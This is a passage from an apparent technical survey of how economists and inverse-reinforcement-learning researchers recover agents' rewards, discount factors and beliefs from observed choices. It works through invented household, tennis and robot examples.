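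3. Bellman's equation then gives the reward for every other action: r(s,a) = V(s) + σ log π(a|s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The analyst never has to solve for the best policy, because the observed choices already show what the agent thought best.

An invented example with two states, low and high household income, illustrates the steps. If the woman stays at home, the chance of high income next year is 10% when income is low now and 50% when it is high. Working raises both chances by 40 percentage points. Suppose that 70% of women in low-income households and 80% in high-income households work, that β is 0.9 and σ is 1, and that staying at home has a reward of zero in both states.

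The second step gives values of 12.61 for low income and 13.24 for high income, a gap of 0.63. Raising the chance of high income by 40 percentage points is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.63, or about 0.23. The log-odds of working are 0.85 in low-income households and 1.39 in high-income ones. Subtracting 0.23 from each leaves rewards for working of 0.62 and 1.16.

### What the analyst has to fix first

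The zeros in that example are hard to defend. They mean that a year at home is exactly as pleasant in a poor household as in a rich one. If staying at home is worth 1 in a high-income household and still 0 in a low-income one, the same steps give different rewards for working:

| | Home worth 0 in both states | Home worth 1 if income is high |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for working, low income | 0.62 | 0.06 |
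| Reward for working, high income | 1.16 | 1.60 |
| Share working now (low, high income) | 70%, 80% | 70%, 80% |
| Share working if work stops affecting income | 65%, 76% | 51%, 64% |

Both columns fit the observed choices perfectly, but their predictions differ when the environment changes, in this case so that working no longer improves the chance of high income. Women in the second column care more about reaching high income, so more of them stop working after the change.

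Magnac and Thesmar showed that an analyst must fix four things: the distribution of the taste shocks, the discount factor, the current reward for one reference action in every state, and the value of that action in the next period. Only one set of rewards for the other actions then fits the data. If any of the four changes, the analyst can find another set that fits equally well. The fourth is needed because they study two-period panels, where the value of the reference action next period has to represent everything that comes later. In a model that runs indefinitely under constant conditions, the other three determine that value.

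Without the last two items, an analyst can still recover the difference in value between some plans. Suppose a woman compares working this year with staying at home, and under both plans she stays at home next year and then does whatever is best. Given the discount factor and the shock distribution, the analyst can use the data to recover the difference in value between the two plans, but not how much of it comes from this year's reward.

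In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2019) also conclude from this result that no data on choices and states can refute the model unless the analyst restricts it further. A good fit is therefore not evidence for the chosen anchor or discount factor. It is not evidence for rational expectations either, because the three steps also work with any other transition probabilities in place of p, and the resulting rewards fit perfectly too.

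Outside information can sometimes replace a guess about the anchor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* cites work by Kalouptsidi, who used data on entry costs and scrap values to estimate the value of each state directly. Rawat and Rust describe another option, in which the analyst knows some policy whose average reward is zero in every state. Knowing this still supplies one piece of information per state, so the analyst must assume just as much as with an anchor.

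### Rewards that fit equally well

The two columns of the table belong to a much larger family. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r(s,a) with

r(s,a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s).

The new reward subtracts h(s) now and, in expectation, adds h of the next state one period later. Along any path, these terms cancel except for the first. The total for every action therefore falls by h(s), which depends on the agent's state and not on her action, so her choices stay the same. The second column comes from the first with h(low) = −1.41 and h(high) = −2.97.

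Cao and colleagues prove that this family contains every reward function that fits the behaviour of an agent who chooses by the logit formula. For any policy that gives each action a nonzero probability and any value function, exactly one reward function produces both, so observed behaviour contains no information about the value function.

An extreme member of the family sets the value of every state to zero, so its reward is just σ log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the observed choice probability. An agent with this reward gains nothing by reaching one state rather than another, so she can ignore the future and still behave exactly like the women in the survey. Magnac and Thesmar credit Manski with the general point that every dynamic model of this kind has a static equivalent that fits the same choices.

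Ng, Harada and Russell called the transformation reward shaping in 1999. In their version, the agent receives h for the state she actually reaches, so the transformation doesn't change the best behaviour in any environment. The inferred reward r(s,a) instead contains an average of h over the old transition probabilities. If those probabilities change, the agent still receives reward for prospects that the action no longer offers, which is why the predictions in the table diverge.

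Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged ant from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with a method whose learned reward had the old dynamics mixed into it. It developed a new way of crawling with a method that estimated h separately and removed it. The proof that this second method recovers the true reward, up to a constant, requires that the outcome of each action is certain and that rewards depend only on the state. Economists can seldom assume either. A person usually cares, for example, about whether she is at work or at home as well as about her income.

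### Watching the agent in a second environment

A change in the environment makes predictions from the wrong reward inaccurate, but it also helps the analyst find the right one. Suppose that working stops affecting income, and that the share of women who work in low-income households falls from 70% to 51%. The log-odds drop from 0.85 to 0.06. Current rewards haven't changed, so the fall of 0.79 must be the value of the extra 40 percentage points that working used to add to the chance of high income. High income is then worth 0.79 / (0.9 × 0.4), or about 2.2, more than low income. This rules out the first column, where the gap was 0.63, and implies that staying at home is worth 1 more in a high-income household, so the analyst no longer has to assume the anchor's reward.

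Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general if the agent has the same rewards in two environments that differ enough. The analyst can then recover the reward function up to an added constant, which never affects choices. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether the environments differ enough. For each action, the analyst writes the matrix I − β₁P₁ for the first environment next to I − β₂P₂ for the second, where I is the identity matrix and each P holds that action's transition probabilities. The analyst then stacks the results for all the actions. With S states there are 2S unknown values, S in each environment, and the stacked matrix must have rank 2S − 1, one less than the number of unknowns because the constant cannot be recovered.

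The condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair met it. So did two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often the agent slipped onto a neighbouring square. When the transition probabilities are estimated, small errors can raise a matrix's rank so that it passes the test when it should fail, so Rolland and colleagues also give a stricter version with a margin for error.

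Many models include a variable that the agent can't influence, such as the weather or the state of the stock market. The test then fails however many environments the analyst observes. Someone may greatly prefer sunny days, but if nothing she does affects the sunshine, the preference never shows in her choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward function can't be recovered in such models.

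They also show that an analyst may not need the full reward function. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, productivity varied for reasons outside the firm's control. Two environments with different volatility gave a rank of 552, short of the required 799. Yet every reward function that fitted both environments also gave the right behaviour in a third, far more volatile one. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they could recover it exactly.

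A second discount factor can take the place of a second environment. If two agents have the same rewards and environment but one is more patient, the difference in their behaviour separates present rewards from future ones, provided their actions lead to sufficiently different states. A known deadline can have a similar effect, since an agent with one period left behaves differently from one with ten. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which observed behaviour up to the deadline determines the rewards, if the rewards don't change over time and the analyst knows the value of the final state.

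All these methods require a stronger assumption of rational expectations than the original problem did. The women must know immediately that jobs no longer improve their prospects. If they are slow to notice, fewer of them stop working, and the analyst underestimates how much they care about income. Waiting until they have learned reduces this problem but gives their tastes more time to change, and the method also assumes that tastes stay fixed.

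### The discount factor as a third unknown

So far we have assumed that the discount factor is known. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, most studies set its annual value between 0.9 and 0.99, while several that estimate it find values below 0.9. The choice matters because an analyst who assumes people are more patient than they are will mistake a weak response to future outcomes for a weak desire for them.

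The usual way to measure patience is to find something that changes a person's future without changing her present. Abbring and Daljord use an example from research by Finkelstein and colleagues on American drug insurance. Insured people paid 25% of the cost of their drugs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost from there to $5,726. Someone who has spent $2,400 pays the same for today's prescription as someone who has spent $1,000, but she is much closer to paying full price. If she is patient, she will start cutting back before she reaches $2,510, whereas if she ignores the future, she will cut back only after passing it.

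Abbring and Daljord state this as an exclusion restriction on current reward: r(s₁,a) = r(s₂,a) for two known states. They also set the anchor's reward to zero. For any trial value of β, the analyst can calculate V from the second step of the inversion, and from it the expected gain in next period's value from choosing a instead of the anchor:

G(s) = Σₛ′ [ p(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a₀) ] V(s′).

With σ equal to 1, the log-odds of action a are its current reward plus βG(s). Subtracting the log-odds in one state from those in the other removes the reward, which is equal in both by assumption:

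log [ π(a|s₁)/π(a₀|s₁) ] − log [ π(a|s₂)/π(a₀|s₂) ] = β [ G(s₁) − G(s₂) ].

The left side comes straight from the data, and β is the only unknown on the right. Econometricians call this kind of equation a moment condition.

Such a restriction may leave several candidates for the discount factor, although applied researchers have often assumed it leaves only one. The unknown β appears both in front of the bracket and inside V, so a low β multiplied by a large difference in prospects can equal a high β multiplied by a small one. Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states in which 50% of agents choose the action in one state and 49% in another. Discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both solve the equation, and each comes with rewards that reproduce all the choices exactly. Picking 0.95 because it looks more normal means relying on the convention again.

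They prove that, except in degenerate cases, the solutions are isolated points and only finitely many lie outside any small neighbourhood of 1. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, posted by Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov in 2025, lowers the limit on the number of solutions to the number of states. Some problems have a single solution. For example, if a bus company replaces an engine next year, the engine will be new after that whatever the company did this year. The present choice then affects the future for only one period, V drops out of the comparison except for a part that the analyst can read from the data, and the equation becomes linear in β.

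Magnac and Thesmar had already proposed a restriction that always makes the equation linear. It holds constant the difference in value between the two plans described earlier, both of which have the agent take the reference action next year. Abbring and Daljord object that it is hard to think of a natural event that would change a person's prospects without changing this difference. They add that applied papers often cite Magnac and Thesmar's theorem to support ordinary exclusion restrictions, which it does not cover.

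Another advantage of an exclusion restriction is that data can refute it. In the household example, working adds 40 points to the chance of high income in both states, so G is the same in both and the right side is zero for every β. But the log-odds differ, so no discount factor is consistent with working being equally pleasant in the two states. These tests still depend on the assumed distribution of the taste shocks. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that if this distribution can take almost any form, every discount factor from 0 up to 1 fits.

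*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) narrows the candidate discount factors with assumptions that economists often make anyway. One is that the cost of entering a market does not depend on current demand, which gives an additional equation for each further level of demand. Others are that rewards rise with income or rise at a diminishing rate, which give inequalities. An analyst left with discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 could calculate the rewards that go with each and discard a candidate whose rewards fall as income rises. This is more principled than choosing by convention, but it works only if one set of rewards satisfies the assumption and the other does not.

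### Present bias

A single discount factor may not describe patience correctly. In Richard Thaler's example, people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but also prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. No constant discount factor β can produce both preferences if apples are worth the same on every date. The usual remedy is to multiply the weight on everything after the present by an extra factor κ, between 0 and 1. Tomorrow's rewards then have weight κβ and the next day's have weight κβ², so the weight falls by a larger proportion from today to tomorrow than from any later day to the next.

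Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov extend the exclusion approach to agents who are present-biased and know that they will remain so. Fang and Wang had studied a similar model, though Abbring and Daljord dispute their proof. Two exclusion restrictions give two equations in the discount factors κ and β, which in general have finitely many solutions. At least three periods of data are necessary, because with only two periods the factors appear only as the product κβ.

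In practice, the two factors are hard to separate even with enough periods. They enter the equations in nearly interchangeable ways, so a finite sample gives a precise estimate of their product but imprecise estimates of each factor. The paper suggests looking for behaviour that only present bias would explain, such as paying to restrict one's own future choices. This seems better because it tests for the reversal directly rather than inferring it from small differences in curvature.

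The paper also discusses an earlier study of margarine purchases by Daljord, Dubé and Kong. A rival brand's price today helps to predict its price next week but should not affect how much a shopper enjoys her usual brand, so it provides a natural exclusion restriction. With a single discount factor, the estimate was 0.41 a week, which gives a reward two weeks away about a sixth of the weight of an immediate one. Shoppers may be that impatient about margarine, but they may also pay little attention to how prices move. The moment condition doesn't separate these explanations, because β multiplies the transition probabilities. Where the condition is linear, if shoppers believe the future depends on today's prices only half as much as it really does, their estimated discount factor will be half the true one.

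## Assuming wants are known and recovering expectations

Sometimes an analyst knows what an agent wants much better than what it expects. In chess, for instance, Rawat and Rust write the reward as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the destination. Anyone who knows the drone's goal is to deliver the pizza can infer from where it leaves the pizza that its map is wrong.

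The simplest way to infer a belief from a choice is to offer two bets with the same prize. Suppose a woman can choose between a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn. The analyst raises the share of red balls until she switches to the urn. If she switches at 30%, she thinks the chance of rain is 30%. Both bets pay the same, so the analyst doesn't need to know how much she wants $100. However, $100 must be worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one.

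### Why one policy is not enough

An agent in a Markov decision process rarely faces such convenient choices. Even when the analyst knows the agent's rewards, a single policy leaves most of the agent's beliefs undetermined, as in the earlier example with three states and two actions.

Even if we know that a tennis player wants to win the point, his choice of direction on a second serve doesn't fully reveal his expectations. He loses the point if the serve misses, so his chance of winning it is the chance that the serve lands in, times the chance that he wins the rally if it does. A server who puts his overall chance at 45% may think that the serve lands in 90% of the time and that he wins half of those rallies, or that it lands in 75% of the time and he wins 60% of them. His choice doesn't reveal the 45% either, because he would choose the same direction if he thought his chance of winning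 was five percentage points lower for every direction.

There are two remedies. The analyst can restrict the form that beliefs may take, or can watch the agent pursue many different known goals.

### What tennis players seem to believe

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, take the first approach. They downloaded 3,587 matches, with about 548,000 serves, from the Match Charting Project, a volunteer database run by Jeff Sackmann. They concentrate on ten hard-court pairings of former world number ones, such as Rafael Nadal serving to Roger Federer.

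In tennis, one player serves for a whole game. The first player to take at least four points and lead by two wins it. If the server's first serve misses, he gets a second. The state is the score, whether this is a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves. The action is to serve to the receiver's left, to his right or at his body. Winning the game is worth 1 and losing it 0, with no discounting. The unknown beliefs are what the server thinks his chances are of landing each serve and of winning the rally that follows.

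With 298 states and three directions, there are 1,788 such chances, and a typical pairing has only 100 to 200 games. Anderson and colleagues therefore describe them all with 32 parameters, letting the chances depend on the direction, the side of the court, whether it is a first or second serve, and whether the server is repeating his last first serve to that side. They also assume the chances stay the same across games, and they could not reject this at the 5% level for any of the ten pairings.

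Anderson and colleagues estimate the chances twice. They first use only the outcomes of the serves, assuming nothing about what the server was trying to do. The second time, they also require the estimates to be consistent with the server making close to the best available choices, apart from small random shocks. Under that requirement, a server who regularly uses all three directions must think them about equally good. The first estimates often show that the directions are not equally good, and Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference to mistaken beliefs.

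They also repeat the second estimate for a server who cares only about winning the current point. The table shows the results for four pairings, as percentages of service games won.

| Server and receiver | Actually won | Expected, if he aims to win the game | Expected, if he aims to win the point | Best possible with the estimated true chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79 | 64 | 81 | 88 |
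| Agassi to Sampras | 87 | 72 | 85 | 94 |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71 | 65 | 71 | 92 |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81 | 76 | 82 | 88 |

If Nadal is trying to win the game, his choices imply that he is far too pessimistic, expecting to win 64% of his service games against Federer when he actually wins 79%. If he is trying to win each point, his choices imply that his overall expectation is about right and that he is wrong mainly about which directions work best. Anderson and colleagues prefer the second account for most players because it fits the data better.

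The last column shows how the mistakes affect the share of games won. Nadal could raise his share against Djokovic from 71% to 92% by serving in the best direction at each score. Small advantages add up over a game, so a player who wins 55% of points wins about 62% of games. A server who knew the true chances and thought only about the current point would do nearly as well as one who planned the whole game, so Anderson and colleagues attribute the losses to wrong beliefs rather than poor planning.

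These gains are probably overestimated. They were calculated as if the receiver doesn't adapt, though Anderson and colleagues accept that he eventually would. The best strategy also exploits any errors in the estimated chances. To check how much this matters, the researchers tested the strategy against 500 random variations of the estimates, and it still beat the players' own strategies. But the variations are centred on the estimates used to design the strategy, so some of the gain could still be noise.

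Other research finds fewer mistakes. If both players play as well as possible against each other, every direction the server uses should win equally often. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were very close to this prediction. Anderson and colleagues think earlier studies missed the differences mainly by ignoring the directions of previous serves. When Anderson and colleagues also ignore previous directions, they can reject equal chances of winning the point for only two of their ten pairings. However, they find that previous directions affect the server's chances in only two pairings, so the evidence for widespread mistakes depends heavily on an effect that is hard to detect.

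The estimated beliefs are a compromise between what the server believes and what is true, because the 32 parameters have to fit the outcomes of the serves as well as the choice of directions. Fitting only the choices would avoid this, but as the second-serve example shows, choices alone provide little evidence of how optimistic a player is.

### What happens if the assumed goal is slightly wrong

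The table contains one test of the method. Winning the game and winning the point are very similar goals, and a server who knew the true chances against Federer would win 88% of games pursuing either. Yet switching the assumed goal changes Nadal's inferred expectation from 64% to 81%.

Effort is another motive that the model leaves out. Suppose a hard serve tires the server by an amount he values at e, measured as a fraction of a game. Let W₊ be his chance of winning the game if he wins this point, and W₋ his chance if he loses it. If he is indifferent between a hard serve and an easy one, then

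(b_hard − b_easy)(W₊ − W₋) = e,

where each b is his believed chance of winning the point with that serve. An analyst who ignores effort sets e to zero and concludes that he thinks the two serves equally good. The error in the inferred belief is e divided by the importance of the point, W₊ − W₋.

This error is larger when less is at stake. Suppose a server wins 60% of points and e is 0.01. At 30–40, when he is one point from losing the game, the point is worth 0.69 of a game, and the analyst underestimates the server's confidence in the hard serve by about 1.4 percentage points. At 40–0, when he will probably win the game anyway, the point is worth only 0.05 of a game, and the error is about 20 percentage points. The method is therefore most reliable when the known goal has high stakes and any other motive is weak.

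The example also suggests that a server may be saving effort if his inferred beliefs about his own serve vary with the importance of the point. Such a pattern isn't conclusive, because the receiver may also relax at 40–0 and so change the true chances. The main model of Anderson and colleagues can't show this pattern, since it lets beliefs depend on the score only through the side of the court.

A wish to stay unpredictable would mislead the analyst too. A server may know that body serves are working well but use them sparingly so that his opponent doesn't learn to expect them. An analyst whose model assumes the receiver never adapts would wrongly infer that the server has a low opinion of body serves.

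Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same database but makes the opposite assumption. In this model, players judge their chances correctly and optimise perfectly, but may care how they win a point. They choose how safe to make the serve. A safer serve lands in more often but is easier to return. Most players serve more safely than they would if they only wanted to win points, and Dupuy infers that they enjoy winning rallies. The estimated weight on winning through a rally is positive for 119 of 151 players, and significantly so for 76. Without this preference, they would win about 0.4 more points in every 100 on serve, and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open would be $33,000 higher.

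An analyst who assumed that players want only to win would conclude from the same caution that they overestimate how often risky serves miss. As supporting evidence, Dupuy notes that top players spend about 90% of their training on rallies from the back of the court, although servers win some 45% of their points on unreturned serves. Players may train this way because they like rallies or because they overestimate how much rallies matter.

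A preference of the size Dupuy finds could explain only a small part of the gap that Anderson and colleagues report. If points were independent, Nadal would have to win about 12 more points in every 100 to raise his share of games won from 71% to 92%. The comparison is rough because one study concerns the direction of the serve and the other concerns how risky it is.

### Watching an agent pursue many goals

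The second remedy is to give the agent many known goals and watch how its actions change. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can be enough to recover the transition probabilities. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent's policy depends on the goal it is given as well as the state.

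A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a state or taking an action there, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. The agent may also receive two sequences and succeed by completing either. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here δ limits the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy.

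Imagine a robot that pushes a door, which opens with an unknown probability p. The analyst asks it to complete either of two tasks:

- Press the green button, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most k times.
- Press the red button, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can always return to the door, so its success depends only on how often the door opens. Both tasks count equally as success, like the two bets with the same prize, so the robot should choose the one it is more likely to complete. Its first button press shows which one it has chosen.

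When k is 0, the green task is nearly impossible unless the door hardly ever opens. As the analyst raises k, the green task gets easier and the red one harder, and a perfect robot switches to green when k reaches the median number of openings. If p is 0.3, it switches at 30, and dividing 30 by the number of pushes gives the estimate 0.3. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives all the transition probabilities.

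An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but not by much. It can choose green only if the chance of at most k openings is at least 1 − δ times the chance of more than k. The matching condition for red keeps the switching point from being far out in either tail of the distribution. Since each push adds two sub-goals and the button adds one, 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201. The error in the estimate p̂ then satisfies

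|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For p = 0.3 and n = 201, the error bound is 0.046 for a perfect agent and 0.065 for one that may succeed only half as often as possible. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. However, an estimate can be close in absolute terms and still miss rare events entirely. For example, a perfect robot that pushes 100 times treats a door that opens once in a thousand pushes like one that never opens.

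Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy places no useful bounds on the transition probabilities if the agent has only immediate goals. The agent's choices show which of two actions is more likely to succeed immediately, but not how likely either one is to succeed. This is the same problem as with the second serve. Deeper goals solve it by making the agent compare the number of successes with a threshold that the analyst controls.

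In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the assumption. The estimates were still accurate on average, and the average error fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

This method is also less sensitive to a small error in the assumed goal. Suppose the robot likes the green button enough to give up 10 percentage points of its chance of success to press it. With p = 0.3 and 100 pushes, it switches at 29 instead of 30, and the estimate falls only from 0.30 to 0.29. Repeating the push turns small differences in p into large differences in the chance of success, so a modest side preference barely changes the estimate. The method would still fail if the robot ignored its instructions and pursued something else.

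Richens and Everitt proved an earlier theorem in 2024, in which the environment varies instead of the goal. It shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment. Suppose smoke and an alarm always appear together. An agent can plan well in that environment without knowing which causes the other. But to plan well after someone disconnects the alarm, it has to know that the smoke will remain.

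### True probabilities or the agent's own

The theorem on many goals recovers the true transition probabilities, which an agent must have learned in some form to be so competent. Richens and colleagues say they are not trying to recover the subjective model behind the agent's actions. The agent's policy contains information about the probabilities, but this doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan. An agent that plans badly may also know more than the method recovers.

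Finding mistaken beliefs requires more than this, because the competence assumption rules out large mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks the door opens 60% of the time when the true figure is 30%. Offered the choice at k = 45, it picks the red task and expects to succeed almost every time. In fact, it succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts, while the green task would almost never fail. The robot is not competent in the required sense, so the theorem gives no useful information about it.

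Richens and colleagues offer a version for this case that assumes the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, rather than in the real world. The same procedure then recovers that model, with the same bound on the error. The robot switches at 60, and the analyst correctly infers that it believes p is 0.6. The analyst could then use these beliefs to infer the robot's goals on other tasks, if the robot holds the same beliefs there. But this version assumes that the robot has a model and acts almost consistently with it. If the robot switches at 60 because it miscounts or plans badly, the analyst will mistake that error for a belief about the door.

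## Recovering both with exclusion restrictions and structural assumptions

Rational expectations are still the standard assumption in dynamic choice models, including the one in *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025). A few econometricians make the bolder claim that an analyst who observes the right kind of variation can infer both what people want and what they expect from behaviour alone. Their methods use changes in behaviour to obtain additional equations, and each method requires an assumption about what stayed the same as behaviour changed.

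### Adding a known payment to the prize

In the study example, the choices of the students revealed only the product of q, their believed chance of winning, and R, the value of the prize. Even that required knowing the cost of studying. Let the cost now be an unknown c, and suppose the school adds a payment w to the prize, so that a winner gets R + w. The log-odds of studying become

−c + 0.9q(R + w).

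Each extra unit of payment raises the log-odds of studying by 0.9q. If 69% of students study without the payment and about 78% study when it is 1, the log-odds rise from 0.8 to 1.25, so 0.9q = 0.45 and q = 0.5.

To find R, the analyst also needs the cost, which they can estimate from choices in a final period. Students in their last term cannot receive a prize later, so their log-odds of studying are just −c. If 27% of them study anyway, because they happen to feel like it that day, c is 1. The original log-odds of 0.8 then imply that 0.45R = 1.8. R is therefore 4, and only one of the three pairs that fitted the 69% equally well remains possible.

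This works because the analyst knows what the payment is worth to the students. If each unit of money were instead worth an unknown amount γ, the slope would be 0.9qγ, and the analyst could again recover only the product qγ, not the belief q. For example, a slope of 0.45 would fit both a student who gives herself a 50% chance and values each unit of money at 1, and a student who gives herself a 25% chance and values it at 2.

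The school could measure γ by also offering students who study a sure payment next period, whether or not they win the prize. Each unit of that payment raises the log-odds by 0.9γ. Dividing the first slope by this one gives q, because γ and the discount factor cancel. The division is valid only if money is worth the same to a student who has won the prize as to one who has not, which is Savage's assumption again. Duraj shows that, under this assumption, sufficiently varied choices can separate beliefs from utilities even when both vary at random.

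The payment must also not affect q. If students compete for the prize, a larger payment makes their rivals study harder, which lowers each student's chance of winning. The slope would then understate q.

### Using the approach of a final period

Analysts of existing data can't add payments, but they can observe how people's choices change with age. An and colleagues base their main result on this. A woman of 45 who is deciding whether to work has many years in which to benefit from a higher household income, while a woman of 59 has only one. If a woman's rewards and beliefs are the same at both ages, any change in her behaviour must come from having fewer years left, and the size of that change depends on how she believes her work affects household income.

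An invented example with two income levels shows how the calculation works. Staying at home has a reward of zero at both levels, the discount factor is 0.9, taste shocks have unit scale, and age 60 is the last year of working life.

| Age | Share working, low income | Share working, high income |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 32.3% | 77.9% |
| 59 | 30.6% | 76.5% |
| 60 | 26.9% | 73.1% |

1. At 60 there is no future to consider, so the log-odds equal the rewards for working, which are −1 with a low income and 1 with a high one. Given these rewards, high income is worth 1 more than low income in that final year.
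2. At 59 the log-odds for low-income women are −0.82, which is 0.18 above the reward. The extra 0.18 must equal 0.9 × g × 1, where g is the amount by which they think working raises their chance of a high income. They therefore think it raises the chance by 20 percentage points.
3. At 58 the log-odds are −0.74, so the future contributes 0.26. Since g is 0.2, a high income at 59 must be worth 1.44 more than a low one. The shares who stay at home at 59 account for 1.08 of this. The other 0.36 equals 0.9 × k × 1, where k is how much a high income this year raises the believed chance of a high income next year for a woman at home. So k is 40 points.

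Often the survey stops before the last year, and the analyst can't read rewards off directly. An and colleagues then remove them by subtraction. Let ℓₜ be the log-odds of working in year t for women in one income group, and Dₜ the extra value of a high income in that year. Because the reward is the same every year, it drops out of the change in the log-odds:

ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁ = βg(Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ).

The values D are also unknown, but the value of a state equals the value of staying at home there minus the logarithm of the share who stay, as in the inversion used earlier. This gives a second equation linking D in one year to D in the next. Combining the two equations eliminates D and leaves an equation that contains only beliefs and observed choice probabilities.

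With J states the unknowns become matrices. Let B contain the differences between beliefs under working and under staying at home, and let C contain the differences between beliefs about staying at home in each state and in the last state on the list. The equation for each year is then

C B⁻¹ Δℓₜ − β⁻¹ B⁻¹ Δℓₜ₋₁ = Δ log πₜ(home),

where Δ means the change since the previous year, each vector has J − 1 entries, and the right-hand side measures every state relative to the last one. The equation is linear in the matrices C B⁻¹ and B⁻¹. Stacking 2J − 2 such years gives enough equations to solve for both, and so for B and C.

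Chou, Ridder and Shi (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Nonstationary Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, also study behaviour that changes over time. They find the parameters of the reward function from a system of linear equations that doesn't involve the transition probabilities, provided the system passes a rank test.

### What the calculation assumes

An and colleagues need the following conditions:

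- The analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the taste shocks, and the shocks affect the next state only through the action.
- Rewards and beliefs do not change over time, so nobody learns.
- Women believe that working changes their prospects, and in sufficiently different ways from different starting incomes. If they thought it made no difference to income, they would ignore the future and their choices would contain no information about what they expected of it.
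- Choice probabilities change enough from year to year for the stacked matrix to have an inverse. The analyst can check this in the data.
- The analyst already knows the women's beliefs for one action in one state.
- To recover rewards as well, the analyst sets the reward for one action to zero in every state.

The second condition is the one that separates preferences from beliefs. In the invented example, the analyst infers a belief because low-income women work less at 60 than at 59. But suppose work becomes more tiring with age, so its reward falls from −0.74 at 58 to −0.82 at 59 and −1 at 60. Low-income women who think working has no effect on income would then behave exactly as in the table.

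The fifth condition is necessary because we can infer only differences between beliefs from choices. Low-income women at home may think they have a 10% chance of a high income next year while high-income women think they have a 50% chance, or the figures may be 30% and 70%. Adding 20 points to the chance in every state and for every action improves all prospects equally, so nobody's choices change. Knowing one belief fixes the level of all the others. If the value assumed for that belief is wrong by 10 points, the others will be wrong by the same amount, but the inferred rewards will not be affected.

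An and colleagues suggest that people may have accurate beliefs in certain extreme states. They cite a survey by Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle in which people's expectations of survival matched the actuarial tables at age 68, though not at other ages.

The method requires less data when the analyst already knows more about beliefs. If the analyst knows one belief distribution, it requires 2J consecutive periods, or six for three income levels. If the analyst knows the beliefs for one action in every state, J + 1 periods are enough, or four for three income levels. In this second case, a panel of 2J periods also determines the discount factor.

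When the data include the last period of decisions, An and colleagues reduce these requirements to 2J − 2 and J − 1. Their count must exclude the last period, because with two states J − 1 is a single period, and choices in a final period can't reveal beliefs about the future.

Analysts can also find the discount factor from variation in whether people will be free to choose. Schneider (2020), in *Identification of Time Preferences in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, gives the example of a bus depot that keeps one spare engine. After using it, the manager has to order another, and a strike may delay delivery and prevent a second replacement. Suppose two states have the same rewards and transition probabilities but different chances of such a delay. If the manager behaves the same way in both, he gives the future no weight. If he behaves differently, the change in log-odds equals β times a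 quantity the analyst can calculate, so β has only one solution, whereas the exclusion restriction that Abbring and Daljord studied can leave several. But as with the margarine shoppers, mistaken beliefs can look like impatience if the manager underestimates the chance of a delay.

### When behaviour does not change over time

Many models have no final period. A firm, for example, may face the same decision every year indefinitely. Its choice probabilities are then constant over time, so the analyst can't use differences between years. An and colleagues replace time with an additional state variable, w. The variable w must enter the reward linearly, and people must know the law by which it changes.

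Suppose the government pays working women a subsidy w of 0, 1, 2 or more units and changes it by a published rule. Each unit adds the same amount to the present reward for working. Suppose also that the log-odds of working in some income group are 0.2 with no subsidy, 0.5 with one unit and 0.9 with two. The first unit raises them by 0.3 and the second by 0.4. A linear reward would make these increases equal, so the difference of 0.1 must come from the continuation value, which is nonlinear in w. Subtracting one increase from the other therefore removes the reward, as subtraction over time did before.

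In return, the analyst needs to know more about beliefs. An and colleagues assume that people know the law of w exactly, that they expect w and income to move independently given the current action, and that the analyst knows all their beliefs about income under one action. That action's reward is again zero everywhere. The extra variable needs at least J + 2 values, which is five when there are three income levels.

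Here the assumption that the present reward is linear in w separates preferences from beliefs. An ordinary exclusion restriction is a special case, since the reward is trivially linear in a variable that doesn't affect it. Linearity is a weaker condition, but it is still hard to defend when w is an amount of money. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth less to people who have more money. If so, the reward is curved in w, and the method will wrongly attribute some of that curvature to beliefs about future income.

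### Tests on simulated data

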